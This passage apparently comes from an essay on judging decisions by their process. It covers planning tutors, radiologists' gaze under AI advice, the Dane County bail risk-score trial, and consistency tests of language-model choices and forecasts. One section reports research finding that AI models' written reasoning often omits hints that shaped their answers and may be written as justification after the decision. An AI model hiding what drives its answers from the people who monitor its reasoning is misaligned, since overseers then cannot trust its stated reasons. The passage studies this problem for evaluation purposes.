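| Same web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning task | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning a day after practice | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
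| Web with equal stakes at every step (practice and test) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

People who received feedback on their search did significantly better than both other groups in every test except the road trip. In the first experiment, feedback on moves did not help significantly more than practice alone, as one would expect if that feedback mixed useful lessons with luck.

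The clicks also show why scores rose in the first experiment. People with feedback on their search started at a corner in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those without feedback. Someone who always started there scored about 67 points more than someone who never did, which is enough to account for the whole gain. The average score of 77 without feedback did not describe a typical player, because most people in that group scored either very well or very badly.

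A further experiment with 417 people separated the effects of the delays and the advice. Delays and advice together raised the score from 75.8 to 87.5. Delays alone brought it to 77.7 and advice alone to 71.8, and neither differed clearly from practice without feedback. Advice alone did surprisingly little, since it showed people exactly what to click. Perhaps people had little reason to read it when mistakes caused no delay.

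### Does the better search carry over?

The flight planning task looked different from the spider's web task and required five steps instead of three, with a $3 fee for each piece of information. But it had the same basic structure, with the largest rewards and penalties at the end, so people could succeed by repeating what they had learned.

The road trip was a harder test. Players had to find a cheap route to any city with an airport by typing city names into a search engine that showed hotel prices. Each search took four seconds, valued at $1. Hotel prices ranged from $100 to $380 in airport cities but only from $130 to $145 elsewhere, so it again made sense to check the possible destinations first.

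On the road trip, the gain over plain practice shrank to about 8 points, and the lead over feedback on moves could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.202). Nearly everyone given feedback on their search had learned to start at the end of the route in the web, but they did so in only 46.3% of road trips, compared with 39.4% in each of the other two practice groups. Before the road trip, Callaway and colleagues had also told people that the game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. They accept that the gain would probably be even smaller in real life.

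In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it wasn't especially effective. They seem to have learned a habit without learning when it helps. In the equal-stakes web, people had no such simple habit to learn. Feedback raised the use of one sophisticated strategy similar to the best one from 0.6% to only 16.8%, although scores still improved.

The tutor also depends on its designers describing the task correctly. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies* reports that ordinary tutors of this kind stopped helping when their model of the environment was badly biased, while a version that allowed for errors in the model still improved people's decisions. A search score calculated from a wrong model would also mislead an evaluator, just as a luck correction would if it used the wrong odds.

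### Radiologists' eyes and AI advice

Researchers use cameras to follow a radiologist's gaze across a scan, because the radiologist doesn't click on boxes to uncover it. They usually count fixations, moments when the eye rests on one place. The older alternative is to ask people to think aloud. This can capture reasons that a camera can't, but Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, point out that talking adds mental work and may change how people approach the task. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* adds that people may not have access to their own thought processes and may forget or invent things, and that the recordings take a very long time to analyse.

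Accuracy figures can show that bad AI advice does harm, but not why. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI gave the right category and 45.5% when it gave the wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The radiologists may have failed to look at the important area, or they may have looked at it and deferred to the AI. Requiring a full search before the AI's opinion appears might help with the first problem, and better information about when the AI is likely to be wrong might help with the second.

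Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. For cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made fewer fixations per second on those cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

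Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area. Less searching may have contributed, but a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems too small to fully explain why readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. All the readings with AI came second, so some of the change in gaze could be due to readers having seen the images before.

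Readers sometimes did better even when the AI was wrong. On cancer-free mammograms where the AI marked something suspicious, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas but gave them suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, and two did with it. The study counted the marks as AI errors, but their low scores may have reassured the readers.

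A narrower search can also go with better performance. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy cases, scoring 0.97 instead of 0.93 on a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search. It probably was when the AI marked the right places, but searching this way could be dangerous when it didn't.

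AI can widen the search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which three radiologists looked at more of the lungs on chest X-rays when boxes marked possible tumours. One was much faster than the other two and covered the least of the lungs. With correct boxes, this radiologist was right about 99% of the tumours, the best score of the three. On the 12 X-rays with a tumour but no box, this radiologist was right about two, compared with eight when reading without AI. The average accuracy of a mostly reliable AI could easily hide a failure like this.

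Without the boxes, the fast radiologist had searched just as briefly and found more tumours than either colleague, though with more false alarms. A short search was therefore not by itself a sign of poor detection. The pilot had only three radiologists, too few to show whether fast readers generally depend more on AI.

### More checking without clearly better answers

Eye tracking can also test whether an explanation of the AI's advice leads people to look at the evidence again. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people with clinical training to look for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays. The AI's advice was wrong on six of them. Half of the participants could open a card showing which part of the X-ray to check and what to look for.

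| When the AI was wrong | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Looks back and forth between advice and X-ray | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the X-ray | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Correctly rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

People with the card clearly looked back at the X-ray more, but Han and colleagues don't treat the small rise in correct answers as evidence of better diagnosis. Researchers who measured only final answers might have concluded that the card did nothing. The trace shows that it changed people's behaviour, which suggests that the remaining difficulty was interpreting the X-ray. But the card told people where to look, so some of the extra looking may have been simple obedience.

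Traces can also contradict what users report. Nagendran and colleagues recorded 19 intensive-care doctors as they prescribed drugs for a simulated patient. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704), but did not look much more at the four explanations beside it. Their ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it. The study was too small to rule out a real difference in attention to the explanations, but it is a reason not to rely on user ratings alone.

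Without a record of what information people looked at, it's harder to interpret the effect of time pressure on people who use AI. Aubreville (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 7% of cases. Under time pressure, this didn't happen more often, but the consequences appeared to be worse and the experts seemed to give the AI more weight. Payne and colleagues could tell whether their students had sped up, become more selective or changed strategy, but researchers who record only the estimates can't distinguish these responses.

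### Looking without seeing

People can look at information without using it. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students’ self-monitoring and learning* describes earlier research in which radiologists looked longer at places where they missed an abnormality than at places where they found one. A long look may mean that the radiologist was uncertain, so an evaluator who rewarded long looks would partly be rewarding difficulty. People can also use information without being recorded consulting it, because they remember it or work it out in their heads. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that some of their players' planning may have gone unrecorded in this way.

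Recording can also change how people search. Mouselab lets people see only one number at a time, which may make them more methodical than they would be with a printed table. A fee for each click changes the task further, because it stands in for the mental effort of thinking ahead, and the designers have to guess how large that effort is. If they set the fee too low, the calculated best strategy will involve more searching than a sensible person would do.

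Experts pose a different problem because they may skip steps for good reasons. An experienced doctor may recognise a rash at once and ask none of the questions on a checklist. Marking this doctor against a novice's procedure would penalise skill. The spider's web avoids this problem because its best strategy is calculated, and that strategy includes leaving most of a route unseen after finding a +48. No one has a comparable calculation for where a radiologist should look.

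Finally, people can search just to look careful. If a hospital scored radiologists on how often they looked back at the scan, they could learn to glance back and forth without thinking. In the web, padding a search lowers the score because each useless click costs $1. Evaluators could similarly charge for time or requests, as Nori and colleagues charged for medical tests. They could also follow Callaway and colleagues, who gave feedback on the search only during practice and paid people in the test for the money they made in the game. People then have no reason to search in a particular way unless it helps.

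### Written reasoning as a trace

Many AI models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, and evaluators likewise question whether the reasoning reflects what drove the answer. They call it faithful if it does.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the evaluator checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't treat a missing reason as evidence that the reason played no part. The figure comes from models that are now old and covers only one kind of influence, and it doesn't measure how much of what models write is false.

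Reasoning models still appear to be more open than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three of them were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, in a comparison that tested only hints about what the user believed.

Researchers can also interfere with the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If deleting half of the reasoning or putting an error in the middle doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that text. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task well without it. But Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. That later text is closer to a justification written after the decision. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be a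 better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard problems than on easy ones, which it could have answered without writing anything out.

Evaluators can also test whether a model's recommendation depends on the reasons it gives. Suppose a model recommends evacuating a town and writes that the high reading on the river gauge was decisive. The evaluator changes the reading to low and asks again. If the model still recommends evacuation, the gauge wasn't decisive. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should train language models to be consistent with themselves, describes tests of this kind and suggests also using them in training. This seems safer than rewarding reasoning that only looks good, since the model's behaviour has to match its stated reasons. But a model might learn to be consistent only on the kinds of changes developers test.

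Even when a model passes these tests, an evaluator may not be able to spot a problem by reading its reasoning. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability because a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. CivWorldBench's checks of intermediate predictions tested whether the steps were correct, not whether they produced the answer.

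AI agents also leave a record of the searches they ran, the files they opened and the tests they ordered. This record is more like a list of Mouselab clicks than like thinking aloud, because it doesn't depend on the model's own account. An agent can still open a document and ignore it, just as a radiologist can look at a tumour and miss it. With an agent, though, an evaluator can test whether the document affected the answer by removing it and running the same case again. The evaluator should run each version several times, because an agent's answer may vary by chance even with the same information.

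## Risk scores for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin

Nobody can rerun a bail hearing the way an evaluator can rerun an AI agent's case after removing a document from its files. If a judge keeps someone in jail, we never find out what that person would have done if released. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School faced this problem when it tested whether an algorithm's risk score helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin.

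### A trial run by case number

Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner, whom the researchers mostly call a "judge", holds a short hearing. The judge can release the person on a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court, or set cash bail, which the person has to pay before release. Some people pay it, so cash bail doesn't always keep a person in jail.

The algorithm is the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula that uses age, current charge and criminal history but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime. A second, local formula uses these to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

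*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors couldn't influence the numbers, so this was about as good as choosing cases at random. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first analysis covers 1,891 people from the first 12 months, each followed for a year, and counts only each person's first case.

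The table combines its counts with figures on agreement from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judges without the score | Judges with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 | 202 |
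| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 | 503 |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, which doesn't show that they decided any better.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) lists other changes the county made around the same time, such as faster hearings and more text-message reminders of court dates. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that a risk tool's effect is hard to isolate when other reforms are introduced alongside it. Random assignment avoids this problem because the reforms affected both groups.

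### What nobody can observe

Suppose 100 people come before a judge, and 20 of them would be arrested again if released. To keep the example simple, the judge either releases each person or holds them in jail, where they can't be arrested again.

| Judge's policy | New arrests on record | New arrests prevented (unseen) | People held needlessly (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 20 | 0 | 0 |
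| Hold everyone | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Hold exactly the right 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Hold 20 at random | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A judge who detains every defendant has the same record as a judge who makes no mistakes, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Judges often know things that aren't in the data. In Dane County they read a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told them about the person's job and family. If judges use this information well, the people they hold are riskier than released people of the same age and criminal record, and an evaluator would be wrong to assume that the two groups would have behaved alike if released.

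### Comparing judges with and without the score

In the published version of the 2024 paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of mistake. A wrongful release is a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Needless bail is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. The records show only wrongful releases, because needless bail depends on what would have happened under a different decision.

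Random assignment gets around this in three steps. The first concerns the defendants who would stay free of arrest if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows what share of defendants they make up, but apart from chance the share is the same in both groups, because a digit in the case number can't affect what kind of person the police arrest.

Second, the judge gave each of these people either a signature bond or cash bail, so in both groups

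share who would stay arrest-free = signature bonds without a new arrest + needless bail

Since the left side is the same for both groups, a rise in one term on the right means an equal fall in the other. Signature bonds without a new arrest went from 494/943 = 52.39% to 503/948 = 53.06% of cases, a rise of 0.67 percentage points. Needless bail must therefore have fallen by 0.67 points. We still don't know how common it was in either group, only the difference. (The 2025 paper prints one line of this argument with the sign reversed, but its final formula is correct.)

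Third, add the change in wrongful releases, which fell from 22.38% to 21.31%. The table repeats the calculation for the trial's other two outcomes.

| Outcome | Change in wrongful releases | Change in needless bail | Change in all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | −1.07 points | −0.67 | −1.74 |
| Missed court date | +0.19 | +0.59 | +0.78 |
| New violent arrest | +0.82 | +1.22 | +2.04 |

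Judges with the score made slightly fewer mistakes on one outcome and slightly more on the other two. All three differences could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error are roughly 5 to 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between the groups, also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, but with margins of error this wide, the trial could have missed an improvement of a few points.

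They also looked for the cases where showing the score would help most. Their best rule would show it only for people with the violence flag and relatively high scores on both scales, which would cut mistakes by about one percentage point.

Those 1,891 cases are about 40% of the trial. The final report, summarised in Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, covers all 30 months and confirms that the score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge didn't. But a new arrest followed in 28% of all cases with the score and 27% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't clearly change either.

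According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### What the comparison assumes

The comparison's main strength is that it doesn't require researchers to know everything the judge knew. But it assumes that the score affects people only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. That may not hold, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision. If a judge who sees a high score adds regular check-ins, and these prevent arrests, then a signature bond has a different effect in the two groups and the equation above no longer holds. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, so a defence lawyer could have warned a client about it.

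The comparison also assumes that the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. Judges who saw it in half their cases may have learned which factors raise the score and applied that knowledge in the other half. Decisions with and without the score would then differ less than decisions by judges who always saw it and judges who never had. Limiting the analysis to first arrests doesn't rule out this effect.

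The definition of a mistake also still depends partly on luck, because releasing someone with a 10% risk counts as a wrongful release if the police arrest that person again. The effect of luck roughly averages out between the two groups, but the method can't show whether any single decision was sound. That would require something like the rational benchmark.

### The score on its own

No part of the trial used the score alone to make decisions, so its performance has to be worked out from cases in which it differed from the judges' decisions. The group without the score had 284 such cases.

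In 195 of the cases, the score recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the records show whether the person was arrested again. Suppose 60 of these people were, close to the 30% rate for everyone on a signature bond. Following the score would have avoided 60 wrongful releases but added 135 cases of needless bail, a net increase of 75 mistakes.

In the other 89 cases, the score recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail. Nobody knows how many of these people would have been arrested again on a signature bond. If none would have been, the score would have avoided 89 mistakes that the judges made, and its total would be 14 lower than theirs. If all would have been, its total would be 164 higher. The true difference lies between these limits, which statisticians call bounds.

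Data from the other half of the trial narrow the range. Judges who saw the score set cash bail against its recommendation in 7.4% of cases, compared with 9.4% for judges who didn't. That leaves fewer unknown outcomes, and because the groups are comparable, researchers can apply what they learn from one to the other. In this example, the range shrinks from about 19 percentage points to about 15. Bounds like these require the same assumptions as the comparison between the two groups of judges, but researchers don't have to guess the missing outcomes.

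Using the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to clearly more needless bail than the judges' decisions did, with generally no significant difference in wrongful releases. It would also have led to more mistakes overall for non-white arrestees and, in the 2024 version of the paper, for all arrestees when the outcome was a new violent arrest.

The method works for any algorithm whose decision researchers can calculate for each case, even one that didn't exist at the time of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried the language model Llama 3, and it also set more needless bail than the judges. Llama 3 is now old, so this result is weak evidence about current models. It also received only the inputs to the risk score, without the police account or anything said at the hearing. Researchers could test a current model on the same cases without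 a new trial, but they would have to check that the published data wasn't in its training data.

### How bad is needless bail?

So far, both kinds of mistake have counted equally. Now let a wrongful release cost 1 and needless bail cost *c*. In the example, letting the score decide instead of the judges would change the total cost by

135*c* − 60 − 89*c* = 46*c* − 60

in the best case for the score, and by

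135*c* − 60 + 89 = 135*c* + 29

in the worst case.

| Cost of needless bail (*c*) | Best case for the score | Worst case for the score | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −37 | +96.5 | Unclear |
| 1 | −14 | +164 | Unclear |
| 2 | +32 | +299 | Judges |

Judges certainly do better than the score when *c* exceeds 60/46, or about 1.3. No value of *c* could show that the score does better, because its worst case is always worse than the judges' decisions.

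The real results follow the same pattern. Allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges did better than the score alone if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrongful release. At lower ratios, they could not tell which did better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and could not show that the score did better at any of them.

People can reasonably disagree about the ratio, *c*. If only these two mistakes matter, a judge should set cash bail when the chance of a new arrest is above *c*/(1 + *c*). The ratio in the flood example is a quarter, which gives the 20% threshold. For bail, a ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a ratio of 1.78 gives 64%.

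These are high thresholds for a county where about 30% of people on signature bonds had a new arrest. At a ratio of 1, giving everyone a signature bond would have caused fewer mistakes than the judges made, unless at least half of the people on cash bail would have had a new arrest without it. The trial can't show whether they would have. Imai and colleagues similarly concluded that the score's recommendations may be too severe unless a new crime is considered bad enough, and that the judges' decisions might also be too severe.

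### People whom bail wouldn't deter

These measures count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have had a new arrest on a signature bond. But bail is useful only if it changes the outcome. Danser and colleagues estimate that cash bail would deter only about 5% of people arrested in Dane County. For the rest, the judge's decision wouldn't affect whether they got into trouble.

Suppose 25 people in 100 would be arrested again if released on a signature bond, and bail would prevent the arrest for five of them. A judge who sets bail for all 25 makes no mistakes by the usual count, yet 20 of the bail orders prevent no arrests. A judge who sets bail only for the five prevents just as many arrests but makes 20 wrongful releases by the usual count.

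Danser and colleagues suggest that low deterrence may also explain why the trial found no effect on outcomes, because even a perfect risk score can't help much if the decision it informs makes little difference. Their other best guess is that the score didn't separate risky people from safe ones very well. People with quite different scores for missing court dates missed them at surprisingly similar rates.

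Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a method based on what would happen to each person under both release and cash bail. It divides people into those who would have a new arrest under both decisions, under neither, only if released, or only if given cash bail. The evaluator can then assign each decision a different value for each group. For example, bail that prevents an arrest can count for more than bail for someone who would have had no new arrest under either decision.

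This requires stronger assumptions. Nobody can know for certain which type a person is, so the researchers have to assume that, among cases with the same recorded information, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the person would behave. They also have to restrict the payoffs. For instance, the penalty for a new arrest after cash bail must be the same whether or not that person would also have been arrested if released.

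Imai and colleagues apply the method to a newer trial of the same score in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Utah judges make the first bail decision online using only documents, which the researchers obtained. The researchers used a language model to help account for the police officers' written statements. The first assumption is therefore much more believable in Utah than in Dane County, where judges also heard from lawyers.

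The Utah data also show that the recommendations aren't always harsher than judges. In Dane County, the recommendation was usually stricter when it differed from the judge's decision. In Utah, the judge set cash bail and the recommendation was release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of those decided with it. The scores come from the same formula everywhere, but each place turns them into recommendations in its own way. The finding that following the recommendations would lead to more needless bail than judges set therefore applies to Dane County and may not hold elsewhere.

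### When arrest stands in for crime

Both trials measured new crime by arrests and similar police records, but police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) uses the term "outcome measurement error" for the gap between what an AI system predicts and what the decision-maker cares about.

Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods would commit a crime if released. In the first, police arrest half of those who do, and in the second a quarter. In both, they also arrest 5% of those who don't. The arrest rates are

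0.50 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 14%

0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 9%

A score trained on these arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as more dangerous, although they behave no differently. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because the comparison between the two groups of judges still uses the same faulty measure.

If the evaluator knows how often police make each kind of error, the correction is simple. Let *r* be the arrest rate, *d* the share of offenders whom police arrest and *f* the share of innocent people whom they arrest. The true crime rate is then

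(*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

which gives 20% for both neighbourhoods. But an evaluator who used the first neighbourhood's value of *d* for the second would get 9%, less than half the true rate. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, developed a method that makes this kind of correction while also allowing for selective labels and the effects of the decision itself. It too depends on good estimates of the error rates, which are hard to get for crimes that nobody reported.

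A poor stand-in can also make good judgement look like a failure to use the AI. Young defendants often get high risk scores because youth is linked to new arrests. Judges sometimes release them anyway, since many hold young people less responsible for their actions. If a young person is then arrested again, the release counts under the usual measures as wrongly ignoring the AI. Guerdan and colleagues worry that this could lead to training that pushes judges towards the algorithm's narrower target.

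A similar conflict arises in child welfare. A screening tool in Allegheny County used placement in foster care within two years as its proxy for abuse and neglect, while social workers were trying to judge whether a child was safe at the time. Social workers' decisions also affect the records used to train such tools. If a social worker gets a family help and the abuse stops, the record shows no later placement. A tool trained on that record could learn that similar families are low-risk and recommend withholding the kind of help that kept the first child safe.

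## Insurance claims and lists of objectives: judging decisions without outcomes

Some decisions have no usable record of outcomes. An insurer deciding which claims to investigate may wait months or years to learn how each one turned out, as Helzner points out, and experts may disagree about which choices are correct. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) therefore tests whether a decision-maker's choices are consistent with one another, which requires neither outcomes nor a list of correct answers.

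Choices fit together if a single set of beliefs and aims could explain them all. Helzner's standard is subjective expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest expected payoff, given one's own probabilities and payoffs (called utilities).

### How closely choices follow expected utility

Real decision-makers meet this standard only approximately, so Helzner measures how close they come. If *V*(*r*) is the expected utility of option *r*, the model gives the probability of choosing it as

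P(choose *r*) = exp(α*V*(*r*)) / Σ exp(α*V*(*j*))

where the sum covers every option *j* on offer. The number α is the decision-maker's sensitivity to expected utility. With two options, only the gap between their expected utilities matters:

P(choose the better option) = 1/(1 + exp(−α × gap))

Utilities run from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. In the flood example, a flood that catches people at home gets 0, a dry night at home gets 1, and evacuating gets 0.8. At a 10% flood risk, staying has an expected utility of 0.9, which is 0.1 more than evacuating. At an 18% risk, staying is still better, but only by 0.02.

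| α | Chance of staying at a 10% risk | Chance of staying at an 18% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 55% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

An official with an α of 0 chooses at random. One with a very large α almost always takes the better option, even when the choice is close. With an α in between, the official gets easy choices right and makes mistakes on close ones.

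### Turning up the randomness

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old. In the insurance task, the model chose one of two to four claims drawn from a pool of 30. Each choice had three possible outcomes: neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved investigation. The other task offered gambles on balls drawn from urns, with prizes of $0 to $3, and the odds were unclear for some urns.

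Each model did each task at five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At each temperature, it did about 100 problems, each shown in three different orders. If temperature makes choices more erratic, α should fall as temperature rises.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature (90% interval) | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | 99% |
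| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) | 77% |

Temperature has a clear effect on GPT-4o's choices, and it may also affect Claude's, though the results there are unclear. Helzner calculates that the Claude insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. There is an estimated chance of about 82% that GPT-4o's slope on insurance is steeper than Claude's, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that the models differ.

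GPT-4o's α on the urns fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Under the two-option formula, a model with either value would choose the better option more than 99% of the time when the gap is 0.1. With a gap of 0.02, that rate would fall from 90% to 74%, so the extra randomness mainly affects choices where the gap is small.

It is also unclear whether α fell because the assessments got worse or because the choices became more erratic. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose between the assessments, and Helzner changed the temperature of both steps.

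### Why beliefs and utilities stay hidden

Helzner could estimate α fairly well, but not the beliefs and utilities behind the choices. Expected utility multiplies the two together, so different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose staying has a utility of 1 if there is no flood and 0 if there is. One official thinks the flood risk is 10% and gives evacuating a utility of 0.8, while another thinks the risk is 30% and gives evacuating a utility of 0.6. Staying then has an expected utility of 0.9 for the first official and 0.7 for the second. Both favour staying by 0.1, so with the same α they are equally likely to stay.

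If the risk is really 30% and the cost is 20, both officials should evacuate, but we can't tell from their decisions to stay which one has misjudged the risk.

Adding gambles with stated odds helps in principle, because the evaluator then knows the probabilities and has to infer only the utilities. But in Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with such gambles narrowed the uncertainty about utilities by only 0.8%. The language-model tasks had the more basic problem of too few items to determine the beliefs, which involved 64 unknown numbers for insurance and 96 for the urns. Thirty items provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, and collecting more choices among the same items would not raise that limit.

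The test is also lenient because the model of beliefs has so many free numbers that it can fit almost any ranking of the 30 claims. A system that consistently ranked claims alphabetically by the claimant's name could get a high α. A low α is ambiguous too, since it could come from random choices or from careful use of some other rule.

### Forecasts that a bettor can exploit

Consistency is easier to test in forecasts, because the laws of probability limit how some forecasts can relate to each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that puts the chances of a Democrat and a Republican winning the US presidency at 60% each.

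Someone who believes both forecasts should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if one party wins, and another 60 cents for the same ticket on the other party. A bettor who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because the parties can't both win. The bettor makes at least 20 cents whatever happens, and the evaluator can spot the mistake in the forecasts long before the election.

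Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters on ten rules of this kind, asking each related question separately. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another, about conditional probabilities, is that if the chance of a flood is 10% and the chance that a bridge fails in a flood is 50%, the chance of both must be 5%. They counted an inconsistency as a violation if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite a total of 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the rule about opposites on more than half of the question pairs.

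They then checked whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, as measured by the Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means they were.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Score on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

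Overall consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, although a second measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Some of this relationship is probably because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. The conditional probability rule predicted accuracy very well, but it was the best of ten rules tested on a small set of forecasters, so its lead may shrink with new models.

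A forecaster can also pass some checks without knowing anything. One who always says 50% satisfies the rule about opposites, but fails the conditional rule because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason the conditional rule was more informative.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers when asked related questions separately. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simpler checks, but those compared the possible outcomes of a single event, which may be easier to keep consistent.

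### Making forecasts consistent can make them worse

Suppose an AI gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. At least one figure is wrong, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, but we can't tell which from the inconsistency alone. An obvious fix is to set both to 45%. As Yuan and colleagues point out, this improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

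Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy particular rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but it did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

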